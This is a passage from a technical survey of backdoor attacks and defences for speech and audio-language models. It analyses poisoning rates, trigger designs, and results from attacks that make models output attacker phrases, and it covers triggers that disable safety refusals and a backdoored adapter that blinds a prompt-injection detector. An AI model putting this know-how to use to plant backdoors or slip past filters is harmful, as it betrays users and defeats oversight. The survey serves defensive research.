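where $f$ is the original model and the added network $g$ outputs almost nothing unless it detects the music. Clean performance then depends on how rarely $g$ responds to anything else, and the attacker can test that before delivering the system. The drawback is that the victim receives a model with an extra component, which a comparison with the published architecture could reveal.

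The aliasing backdoor exploits strided layers, which save work by computing an output only at, for instance, every second or fourth position. Skipping positions is a form of sampling, so it can turn a fast pattern into a slow one. Suppose the input alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. A layer that averages each pair of values removes the pattern, while a layer that keeps only the first value of each pair turns it into a constant $+1$, which later layers can't distinguish from a real constant signal. An attacker who sets the layer's weights can therefore decide whether such a pattern gets through and what it looks like afterwards. Wen and colleagues say the attack takes few resources and no data.

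GhostB is an attack on federated learning. Its trigger is the behaviour of neurons that produce specific values, and the attacker doesn't modify any training recordings. The malicious participant presumably alters either the training of their own copy or the update they send, which would put GhostB under victim model fine-tuning by the earlier test. The number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of effort for all three attacks, and it would be better to consider how much of the model the attacker has to change and whether the victim could notice.

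### One voice as the trigger

The attacks so far show what control over training makes possible, but not how much better controlling training works than ordinary poisoning. *You Are the Trigger* provides the best evidence on that question by comparing the two methods with the same number of training steps. The trigger it uses is one person's natural voice, so the attacker needn't do anything once the model is in use.

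The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers took two minutes of her real speech from VoxCeleb2 and 18 minutes of speech cloned from her voice, and changed every transcript to "I am hacked". They repeated these clips twelve times and mixed them with 3,920 correctly transcribed clips of other people. For the baseline, they trained Whisper-medium on this mixture for 10,000 steps. Apart from the attacker's choice of settings, this is ordinary dirty-label poisoning, but with a very high share of poisoned data. If the clips last eight seconds on average, the repeated ones make up nearly a third of the mixture.

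The two-phase version spends its first 4,000 steps on correctly transcribed audiobooks, with the loss

$$L = L_{transcription} + 0.3\, L_{speaker}$$

The second term comes from a temporary classifier trained to identify which of 251 people is speaking. This pushes the model's encoder, which turns sound into features, toward making differences between speakers more prominent. The researchers then remove the classifier and train on the poisoned mixture for 6,000 steps.

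In a harder task, the model had to transcribe the target's speech correctly except for adding or removing a negation, such as changing "didn't" to "did". The changed words counted 50 times as much as the others in the loss, apparently in both versions, so even this baseline needed some control over training. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds. False positives are other people's clips that activated the backdoor.

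| Measure | One phase | Two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, attack success rate | 84.9 ± 15.8% | 83.5 ± 13.2% |
| Fixed phrase, false positives | 2.5 ± 2.2% | 0% |
| Fixed phrase, word error rate on LibriSpeech | 5.43 ± 0.22% | 4.15 ± 0.15% |
| Negation, attack success rate | 12.6 ± 4.8% | 35.0 ± 10.5% |
| Negation, false positives | 4.0 ± 4.9% | 1.6 ± 1.4% |
| Negation, word error rate on FLEURS | 22.7 ± 0.6% | 19.7 ± 0.5% |
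| Negation, word error rate on VoxPopuli | 23.1 ± 1.2% | 20.4 ± 0.5% |

For the fixed phrase, the extra phase made no clear difference to success. Elsewhere the paper reports 90.2 ± 14.3% success and 1.7% false positives for what seems to be the same two-phase set-up. With those figures, the difference in success between the two versions is still much smaller than the spread between runs, and the advantage in false positives nearly disappears. For negation, success almost tripled with the extra phase, a difference of about 3.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong for three runs of each version. The paper's text reports 1.6% false positives in both versions, so the improvement in false positives is doubtful here too.

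The lower word error rates may come from additional training on ordinary transcription rather than from the speaker term. The first phase included ordinary transcription of 28,539 LibriSpeech clips, while the one-phase model trained on only 2,000 and spent more steps on poisoned data. Testing a third version, with the same first phase but without the speaker term, would show how much that term contributes.

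There is better evidence that the first phase changed how the backdoor works. A simple classifier could identify Dench's voice from either model's encoder features with about 98% accuracy, so both sets of features contained the information. But whether the speaker was Dench explained 72% of the variation along the features' main axis in the two-phase model, and less than 1% in the one-phase model.

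The researchers then took 16 recordings that activated the backdoor only in the two-phase model. When they copied the features from one late encoder layer of that model into the one-phase model, the one-phase model output the attacker's phrase for 12 of the recordings. Copying features in the other direction, from the seventh layer onwards, switched the backdoor off.

#### How reliable is it?

The fixed-phrase attack also worked on Parakeet, another transcription model, and on two audio-language models from the Qwen2.5-Omni family. The table shows the results for Dench's voice, with figures for the original models in brackets. The training did not use FLEURS or VoxPopuli.

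| Model | Attack success rate | False positives on VoxCeleb2 | Word error rate, FLEURS | Word error rate, VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 ± 14.3% | 1.7 ± 2.9% | 13.24% (6.69%) | 16.21% (12.48%) |
| Parakeet | 97.0 ± 1.3% | 0% | 10.29% (9.2%) | 14.67% (13.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 ± 13.7% | 3.8 ± 1.3% | 30.92% (5.87%) | 14.61% (13.84%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 ± 5.4% | 3.8 ± 1.3% | 26.32% (9.90%) | 10.44% (12.88%) |

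Success rates on Whisper varied widely between runs. Rates of 98.5%, 98.5% and 73.7%, for example, would give the reported average and standard deviation. An attacker who can test the model before releasing it could publish the one from the best run.

The damage to clean performance would be harder to hide. Whisper's error rate on FLEURS roughly doubled. None of those recordings produced the attacker's phrase, so the extra errors were ordinary mistakes. Some may come from fine-tuning on a small mixture, which could harm the model even without poisoned clips. But the smaller Qwen model output "I am hacked" for 26% of FLEURS recordings and the larger one for 19%, which anyone testing them on that dataset would notice.

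Dench was also an unusually easy target. With four other actors, Whisper-medium's average success rates ranged from 50% to 68%. With the same four, the average was 26% for Whisper-small, 60% for Whisper-medium and 87% for Whisper-large. It was 62% for Parakeet and between 18% and 32% for four audio-language models.

Voices similar to the target's can activate the backdoor by accident. With Naomi Watts as the target, 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar speakers activated it in Whisper-medium, and ten of those speakers did so at least once. With Dench as the target, 22 of the 40 clips from two speakers with her accent activated it in Whisper-large, but no clips from other speakers with that accent did.

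The researchers also distorted Dench's recordings before giving them to Whisper-medium. Average success stayed above 80% with added noise or moderate echo, but fell to 53.2% when they limited the sound to telephone frequencies, with a standard deviation of 49 points across three runs. That average and spread are possible only if the backdoor hardly worked in at least one of the runs.

If the model instead adds a harmful instruction to the transcript, an AI agent that acts on the transcript will often carry it out.

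#### Two defences

This attacker publishes a finished model, so the victim can still retrain it or change its input audio. The researchers tested further training on clean speech, with two of the other actors as targets. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
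|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning Whisper on clean data almost removed the backdoor, whichever clean data the victim used, so this attack mainly threatens people who use the model as they received it. In the Qwen model, only clean data that included the target's voice removed the backdoor for both actors. VoxCeleb data without the target almost removed it for Patel but left much of it in place for Watts. A victim who doesn't know who the target is can't be sure of including the right voice. FAB survived ordinary fine-tuning better than the Whisper backdoor did, but the two attacks differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear.

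The other defence makes the speaker's voice harder to recognise before the audio reaches the model. One method, McAdams, shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the rhythm and intonation. Another, ASR-BN, regenerates the speech in a different voice. McAdams cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13%, and ASR-BN cut it to almost zero.

An attacker who expected this could add anonymised recordings of the target to the poisoned data. That brought the success rate back to 74–99% for McAdams and 53–91% for ASR-BN. The comparison doesn't include a false-positive rate for other people's anonymised speech, so the model may have learned to respond to anyone's anonymised speech. That would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

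### Does control raise the success rate?

Wen and colleagues give no side-by-side results for their claim, and success rates from different papers can't settle it. Koffas and colleagues reached 100% with an ultrasonic trigger and less than 1% of the data poisoned, without changing the training procedure. The two-phase attack on Whisper-medium had much more control over training and reached 90.2%. This difference doesn't show that control makes attacks less effective, because choosing one of ten words in response to a tone that no clean clip contains is much easier than transcribing everyone correctly except one person. FAB is even harder to compare, because it has no target label and its results measure general damage.

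Many poison-only attacks also succeed so often that control over training can add little. If an attack already works 99% of the time, control over training can add at most one percentage point, and a test with 200 recordings would probably miss that difference because its standard error is about 0.7 points. A fairer test would use few enough poisoned clips that the poison-only attack works about half the time, then change one part of the training while keeping the model, trigger and poisoned clips the same.

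Two studies come close to measuring what control over training adds. In *You Are the Trigger*, the extra training phase did not measurably raise the success rate for the fixed phrase, but raised it greatly for negation. In SPBA, the attack based on regenerated speech, rebalancing the loss raised an already high success rate only slightly, but cut the number of poisoned clips needed for each trigger by more than half. Control over training therefore seems to help most when the attacker has little poisoned data or wants something more complicated than a fixed output. The other works that Wen and colleagues list under victim model fine-tuning add little evidence on this question, and BAGS, which chooses which examples to poison, doesn't need control over the victim's training.

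Such attacks also don't seem to need more training. The two-phase attack used 10,000 steps, the same as its baseline, and FAB needed only one pass through its data.

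## Which part of an audio-language model carries the backdoor?

Most audio-language models chain an audio encoder $E$, a connector $C$ that fits the encoder's features to the language model, and the language model $M$ itself. For a recording $x$ and a written instruction $q$, the output is

$$\hat{y} = M\big([\,C(E(x)),\; q\,]\big)$$

The square brackets join the sound and the instruction into one sequence. A click can control the answer only if the encoder registers it, the connector passes it on, and the language model responds to it.

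*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang et al., 2026) describes two other designs. In some systems, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the text, so a click can affect the answer only by changing the transcript. Other models, such as Moshi, turn sound into discrete units that the language model processes much as it does words.

### Parts from different suppliers

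Developers usually start from a published encoder and a published language model, then train a connector to fit that particular pair. To adapt the language model cheaply, many keep its weights fixed and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix $W$ with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 2,048 columns, so the two together hold 65,536 weights, or 1.6% as many as $W$. The trained corrections together form an adapter, a small file that developers can share separately from the language model.

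A finished system may combine an encoder from one group, a language model from another and an adapter from a stranger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, writes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters and that users often install them after only a quick check.

### Poisoning one part at a time

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier and colleagues tested which of the three parts can learn a backdoor. The encoder was WavLM, and they trained the last 15 of its 24 layers. The connector was a three-layer convolutional network. The language model was the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which they adapted with LoRA. The system could transcribe a recording and state the speaker's gender, age and emotion.

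The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the speech. For transcription, the attack poisoned 5% of the training examples and used a fixed sentence as the target. For the other tasks, it poisoned 7.5%, with "angry", "female" and an age of 25 as the targets. The emotion recordings came from 91 actors, each speaking the same 12 sentences in six emotions.

They then varied which parts they trained on the poisoned data. In the table, "poisoned" parts trained on this data. "Clean" and "reused" parts stayed fixed, with clean parts taken from a clean model and reused parts from the fully backdoored model. "Retrained" parts trained on clean data alongside the reused part. The last two columns show attack success rates.

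| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Poisoned | Clean | Clean | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | Clean | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Clean | Clean | Poisoned | 0.0% | 57.1% |
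| Reused | Retrained | Retrained | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Retrained | Reused | Retrained | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Retrained | Retrained | Reused | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Keeping any one part clean did not protect the system. The encoder could carry the backdoor almost on its own, but the language model alone never learned it for transcription. In a clean model, the click hardly changed the features from the encoder and connector, so the language model had little to respond to. Some trace of the click must still have reached the language model, because the emotion backdoor worked 57.1% of the time.

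Fifteen layers of the WavLM encoder have many more trainable weights than a LoRA adapter, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a component's position from the effect of its number of trainable weights. A larger adapter might have done better.

Small differences in the emotion column probably mean little. Clean accuracy on emotion ranged from 46.4% to 70.6% across the ten set-ups and had no obvious connection to which parts were poisoned. The test set contained a tenth of the actors, or about nine people, so a few unusual voices could shift the results. Clean transcription varied much less, with word error rates between 1.1% and 2.9%.

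The attack's success also depended on the encoder. When Fortier and colleagues poisoned the whole system but replaced WavLM with wav2vec 2.0, the attack still succeeded 93.9% of the time on transcription, but only 74.1% on emotion and 51.8% on age. With Whisper's encoder, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on all four tasks.

### Why the emotion backdoor survived reuse

The last three rows of the table cover the case of a developer who downloads one backdoored part and trains the rest on clean data. Only the encoder clearly passed on its backdoor, and only for emotion. The 19.1% and 17.2% for the other two parts are weak evidence of a backdoor. A clean model that recognises six emotions with 61.2% accuracy would label about 8% of recordings of other emotions "angry" if its mistakes were spread evenly. Real mistakes are uneven, so a clean model could have a higher rate.

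To see where the backdoor disappeared, Fortier and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of 100 recordings with and without the trigger. After the poisoned encoder, the similarity was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After a connector trained on clean data, it rose to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only to 0.93 for emotion.

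They suggest that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's output plainly contradicts the correct one. The attacker's sentence is a wrong transcript for every recording, and "female" is a wrong label for a man's voice. Emotions are more ambiguous, so "angry" is often a plausible answer.

The contents of the clean data probably matter too. The data includes angry speakers, so the new connector and language model learn to recognise anger. If the poisoned encoder makes a recording with a click resemble angry speech, they may answer "angry" even though no click appeared in their training data. No clean recording has the attacker's sentence as its transcript, so they don't learn to produce it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the clean data also includes women's voices and the gender backdoor still failed. The age backdoor may have failed partly because only an answer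 of exactly 25 counted as a success.

The result doesn't show that an unknown encoder is safe to reuse. This attack was not designed to survive clean training, and another attack, FAB, which directly changes an encoder's features, survived ordinary fine-tuning for transcription.

### Why transcription needed repeated clicks

One click was enough to trigger the backdoor when the model was identifying emotion, gender or age, but not when it was transcribing speech. To name an emotion, the model combines evidence from the whole recording into one answer, so a strong signal at one moment can decide it. Each word in a transcript depends mainly on its own stretch of sound, so a click changes the features near it but leaves clear evidence of the words spoken several seconds later.

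Fortier and colleagues therefore repeated the click at random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, or about nine times in a ten-second recording. In the emotion task, this lowered the success rate by about 10%, perhaps because the model treated the clicks as background noise. A speaker's natural voice, the trigger in *You Are the Trigger*, avoids the problem because it lasts as long as the speech.

### How poisoned examples hide among the features

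Some filters rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model. The model should represent a poisoned recording and a truly angry one with the same label differently, because it responds to a click in one and a tone of voice in the other. Fortier and colleagues tested this by taking the encoder's features for all training examples with the target label, reducing them to 20 dimensions and sorting them into two clusters. For transcription and age, which have no fixed classes, they assembled a comparable set of examples.

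Neither cluster isolated the poisoned examples in any of the four tasks. In three tasks, the clusters mostly separated men from women. In the age task, for example, 98% of the recordings in one cluster were of men and 35% were poisoned.

This seems to conflict with the similarity of 0.62 for transcription, which indicates that the trigger changed the features a great deal. The small share of poisoned examples may explain both results. The clustering method looks for the split that leaves the least variation within each cluster. If a property divides the examples into shares $p$ and $1-p$ whose averages lie a distance $d$ apart, splitting on it removes this much variation:

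$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With equal numbers of men and women, splitting by gender removes $0.25\,d^2$. The transcription test contained 500 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so $p$ is about 0.048 and splitting by poison removes only $0.045\,d^2$. For the poison split to remove more than the gender split, the trigger would have to move the features about 2.3 times as far as the difference between men and women. In the emotion task, poisoned examples made up roughly a quarter of those labelled "angry", so the trigger would have to move the features only slightly further than that difference.

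With four clusters, one isolated the poisoned examples in each task. The model had therefore stored the difference between poisoned and clean examples, but less prominently than other properties of the speech. Other clusters reflected those properties. In the emotion task, for example, 84% of one cluster was people saying "It's eleven o'clock". Someone who didn't know which examples were poisoned would have had trouble telling which cluster to remove.

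### Answers to harmful requests

The attacks described so far make a model output a fixed label or sentence. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin and colleagues instead use the trigger to switch off a model's refusals. Developers train audio-language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. The backdoored model still refuses these requests in an ordinary recording but answers them when the trigger is present.

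They built AudioSafe to train and test such backdoors. It has 2,000 items covering nine kinds of risk: harassment, child abuse, malware, physical harm, politics, privacy, fraud, economic harm and hacking. They put a trigger into 5% of the training items (at most 100 recordings) and mixed in 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to keep the model useful.

Here, the attack success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have perfect clean accuracy. A confused reply may be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so a fall in one measure needn't mean a rise in the other.

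The triggers were a change of accent, speed, volume or emotion, or added background noise. The table shows attack success rates on AudioSafe. The last column is calculated from clean accuracy and averaged over the three models.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Untriggered requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
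| Noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 0.7% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 1.1% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 10.4% |

Speed, emotion and noise triggers also worked on three other collections of harmful requests, with average success rates between 90% and 100%. The accent trigger succeeded 53.0% of the time on AdvBench, one of these collections, but the same models also failed to refuse 45.3% of requests without the trigger. Much of that success may therefore reflect a general weakening of refusals.

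Volume probably failed as a trigger because the models barely detected it. On a logarithmic spectrogram, doubling a recording's amplitude adds about 6 decibels everywhere and leaves the pattern unchanged. If the software then adjusts every recording to a common level, the trigger disappears before it reaches the encoder. The poisoned examples would then look like ordinary harmful requests paired with the wrong answer, which could explain why the volume-poisoned models refused untriggered requests less reliably.

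Emotion triggers needed the fewest poisoned examples overall, passing 90% success on all three models at a poisoning rate of 3%. MiniCPM-o learned speed and noise triggers from few examples, reaching 85.6% success at a rate of 2%, while the two Qwen models usually needed more. Accent triggers became steadily more successful up to a rate of 5%, the highest tested. Volume triggers never worked.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice during training, because the loss with poisoned data stayed close to the loss with clean data. This test can't distinguish a working backdoor from a failed one. On Qwen2-Audio, the variance of the difference in loss was 0.0038 for speed, which always worked, and 0.0034 for volume, which almost never did.

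The success rates would be easier to interpret with a control using the original models, because changes in speed and background noise can sometimes get past a model's refusals without a backdoor. Wen and colleagues describe an attack that tries such changes until one works. The near-perfect rates are probably too high for this to explain fully, but it could account for part of the weaker ones.

The experiments don't show which part of each model learned the backdoor. Speech encoders already represent emotion and speaking rate to some extent, so a language model might learn to respond to them even if the encoder stayed fixed. Repeating the attack while training only one part at a time would test this.

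### Do larger models make fine-tuning attacks impractical?

Wen and colleagues predict that backdoor attacks based on fine-tuning will become impractical as models grow. They encourage research on attacks that need no fine-tuning or only parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, so their prediction is mainly about attacks that update all of a model's weights.

Updating every weight in a model takes much more memory than training a LoRA adapter. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight it updates, to store the weight, its gradient and several running averages. Updating all the weights in a model with 7 billion of them therefore takes about 112 gigabytes, not counting the data the model processes. With LoRA, the fixed weights take 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in total, and an adapter 1% as large as the model adds about 1 gigabyte.

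In a poison-only attack, the victim also pays for the training. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, consider services that fine-tune a model on whatever data a customer uploads, which may be poisoned. They tested such backdoors by using LoRA to fine-tune two models that accept images, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

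#### Backdoored adapters

Lelle studied adapter backdoors in more detail, using text models. The adapter's stated purpose was to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. The trigger, a reference to a particular internet standard, made the adapter classify any prompt as harmless. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time when 10 poisoned examples were added to 546 clean ones, and 100% of the time when 25 were added. Clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as with no poisoned examples.

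With 5 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model and never on the smaller one. Two model sizes don't establish a trend, but larger Whisper models were also easier to backdoor in *You Are the Trigger*.

The size of the adapter mattered more. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged only 52.8%, while those of ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%. Clean accuracy hardly differed, so an adapter can be large enough for the intended task but too small to learn a backdoor reliably.

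Lelle also looked for the backdoor inside the language model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in the middle-to-late layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%, while replacing the output of an attention matrix made no meaningful difference.

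Other work on adapters has also focused on text and images. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests five kinds of backdoor in third-party adapters for text models, including one that activates only when three triggers appear together. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to plant their text backdoors because it took less time and computing power than full fine-tuning.

A backdoor triggered by a click would probably work poorly if only the adapter carried it, judging by the results for TinyLlama. A spoken phrase might work better as a trigger, because a clean encoder and connector already pass on the words. Testing a text-trained adapter with spoken versions of its trigger would show whether the backdoor also works with speech.

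The table shows the sizes of the models tested. Success rates are left out because the tasks differ too much to compare.

| Work | Input | Parameters | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | Speech | 1.1 billion in the language model | Partial training of the encoder, LoRA |
| Lin and colleagues | Speech | 7 billion for Qwen2-Audio | Training on poisoned data |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Speech | Up to 30 billion in audio-language models | Fine-tuning |
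| Rong and colleagues | Images and text | 7 and 8 billion | LoRA |
| Lelle | Text | 1 to 7 billion | LoRA |

Fine-tuning attacks remained practical on the openly available audio-language models studied in 2025 and 2026. The results apply less to the largest commercial models, because outsiders usually can't change their weights.

#### Putting the backdoor in the prompt

Wen and colleagues cite ICLAttack, from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), as an example of an attack without fine-tuning. It exploits in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. In one version, the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative film reviews among these examples and leaves their labels correct. When a user's review contains the same sentence, the model tends to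 label it negative.

The attack worked on models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters, and its success rate averaged 95.0% on the OPT family. On film reviews, the success rate with poisoned examples fell from 98.7% on the smallest OPT model to 85.2% on the one with 30 billion parameters. On a dataset of offensive language, it was 100% for all five OPT models in that size range.

This avoids training but requires access to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls how the model is deployed and that users can only submit queries. Such an attacker could often write a harmful instruction directly, although correctly labelled examples would look less suspicious to anyone reading the prompt. The backdoor is also easier to remove because the weights never change, so replacing the examples is enough.

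Research on these attacks has continued for text, and *ICLShield* (2025) presents what it calls the first defence against them. There seems to be no published equivalent for audio-language models. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes audio backdoors only as data poisoning during training. An audio version would need several solved examples with recordings in the prompt, which take up a lot of space. If an encoder produces 25 vectors per second, eight ten-second recordings fill 2,000 positions before the user's own input. The model would also have to learn from audio examples as readily as text models learn from written ones.

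## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model or in the audio the model receives in use. The class of attack determines which of these the defender can inspect. After a poison-only attack, the defender can search the training data for the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a backdoored model can inspect only its weights and the incoming audio, and a customer of an online speech service can only send recordings and read the answers.

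Researchers designed most of the available defences for images. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collected seven of them and tested as many as possible on images, text and spoken commands. Its audio tests used a small convolutional network on *Speech Commands*, with 10% of the data poisoned. The benchmark does not yet cover tasks that combine sound and picture.

### Filtering the training data

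Activation clustering groups the examples under each label by their internal features and discards the cluster that looks unlike the rest. In Fortier and colleagues' audio-language model, the two main clusters mostly separated men from women, which would have misled such a filter. Guo and colleagues tested the defence on two attacks on speaker verification, MASTERKEY and an older attack that uses pure tones. It found all the older attack's poisoned clips, but only 28% of MASTERKEY's at a poisoning rate of 15%, and 8% at a rate of 2%. MASTERKEY's trigger has a roughly average voice, so its features lie among those of real speakers and don't form a separate cluster.

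The same property makes the trigger easy to find another way. Guo and colleagues run every clip through a clean speaker model and average the resulting features $e_i$ over the $N$ clips. They then measure how far each clip is from this average:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot \bar{e}}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{e} \rVert}$$

The filter removes clips that are unusually close to the average voice. An idealised case shows why real voices are not that close. If 50 speakers had completely unrelated voices, each would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ to the average, and a distance of $1 - 0.14 = 0.86$. A trigger that points in the same direction as the average has a distance near zero.

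Guo and colleagues tested the filter on 50 poisoned clips and 2,500 clips from 50 speakers. With a threshold of 0.1, it removed all the poisoned clips and no others. They define the filter with the distance above but report the test with ordinary straight-line distance. They tested it only on their own attack. It would probably miss a click added to someone's normal speech, since the result still sounds like that person. An attacker who knew about the filter could also choose a voice slightly off-centre. That might make the trigger match fewer people, but Guo and colleagues did not test how much less effective the attack would be.

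On spoken commands, activation clustering did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues report that it caught about 32% of the poisoned clips, and their other detection figures imply that it also flagged about 32% of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 64%, lower than the 90% that a filter would get by flagging nothing, though Yu and colleagues call its results promising.

A defender who controls training can also act while the model learns. Anti-backdoor learning finds examples whose loss falls unusually fast, then trains the model to unlearn them. In Yu and colleagues' image tests without added noise or wrong labels, it cut attack success to below 2%, but also lowered clean accuracy by at least 18 points. In the matching audio tests, an attack that blended a sound into the clips still succeeded 93.5% of the time. Against the opportunistic attack, which uses everyday noise, the defence left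 clean accuracy at 4.4%.

#### Poisoned accounts in voice authentication

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, built a filter for one trigger, the raised pitch and inserted high tone of PBSM. They applied it to user accounts with ten three-second recordings each. In 5% of the accounts, every recording carried the trigger. In another 5%, half the recordings were of an attacker, so that the system would learn to accept the attacker as the user. This second attack uses no trigger, so it doesn't create a backdoor.

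The filter measures the energy near the expected tone in each frame and marks frames where that energy exceeds a multiple of the recording's average. It also computes a weighted score from the average pitch, the energy above 4 kHz and how much each varies. An account with enough suspicious recordings counts as triggered, and a person reviews unclear cases.

According to the paper, this stage missed no triggered account. In VoxCeleb, it wrongly flagged about 3% of legitimate accounts (28) and sent 59 accounts for review. In LibriSpeech, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% (30) and sent 112 for review. Because only about one in twenty VoxCeleb accounts carried the trigger, more than a third of the accounts flagged there were legitimate.

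A convolutional network then classifies the accounts as legitimate, attacked or triggered. On the two datasets, it found 96% to 98% of the triggered accounts and 94% to 95% of the attacked accounts, which contain an attacker's recordings. Between 19% and 29% of its "triggered" labels were wrong, as were 24% to 32% of its "attacked" labels.

The paper also reports that the defence reduced attack success from at least 95% to between 4% and 15%. The higher figure is the share of triggered recordings that fool a backdoored model, but the lower figures seem to be the share of triggered accounts that the network misses, so they don't measure the same thing. The samples were also small. One missed account in 24 would give the 4.17% reported for LibriSpeech, and one in nine would give the 11.11% for VoxCeleb.

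The network learned from labelled examples of the attack, which a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and adapted to it, for instance by lowering the pitch instead of raising it.

### Checking the incoming audio

An input check needs no training data and usually no access to the weights, so it can guard against either kind of attack. One of the best known, STRIP, mixes the input with other recordings and checks whether the prediction changes. Adding another person's speech should make the prediction less certain if it depends on the words, but if a trigger controls the prediction, it should stay the same with high confidence.

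STRIP measures confidence by entropy. For $N$ mixtures and $M$ classes, with $y_{n,i}$ the probability that the model gives class $i$ for mixture $n$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

With ten possible words, a prediction has an entropy of about 0.1 bits if the model gives one word a 99% probability, 1 bit if it splits the probability equally between two words, and 3.3 bits if it splits it equally among all ten. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy is below a threshold set on clean recordings. One weakness is that entropy is also low when the prediction changes from a confident "yes" to a confident "stop".

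#### SpeechGuard

SpeechGuard, by Xin and Lv, adapts STRIP to speech and then tries to remove the trigger. They posted the paper in July 2026, but it dates from a 2024 conference. It tests only triggers that are added sounds. Plain STRIP mixes recordings without regard to their volume, whereas SpeechGuard scales the added recording to suit each input, as FlowMur does with its trigger. The experiments use a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, which means the added recording has a tenth of the input's energy.

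The second stage masks parts of each flagged clip's spectrogram. An ideal mask keeps each cell where the speech has more energy than the trigger and sets the others to zero. In practice, the defender doesn't know the two energies separately, so a neural network estimates the mask from the flagged clip. The table shows the results for a recurrent network on *Speech Commands*. The two middle columns give the share of triggered clips that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of clean clips.

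| Trigger | Missed, 1% false alarms | Missed, 5% false alarms | Attack success after masking | Clean accuracy lost by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 31.8 points |
| Everyday noise, such as a whistle | 16.1% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 7.8 points |
| 6 kHz pulse | 10.0% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.6 points |

(Xin and Lv describe the 6 kHz pulse as ultrasonic and inaudible, but it is well within human hearing.)

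Clips that the detector misses skip the masking, so detection and masking have to be judged together. At a 5% false-alarm rate, attacks using everyday noise would still succeed about 8% of the time if every missed clip activates the backdoor. Ordinary users lose little accuracy, because only wrongly flagged clips are affected. Even for random noise, a 32-point loss on 5% of clips lowers overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

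The masking network's training is harder to justify. Xin and Lv compute its target masks by comparing detected clips with clean counterparts, usually clips with the same label. In real use, the defender receives only the triggered clip and would have to work out what the speaker had said to find a counterpart. Xin and Lv also did not test an attacker who knew about the mask and placed the trigger in the same frequencies as the speech.

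#### Removing everything that is not speech

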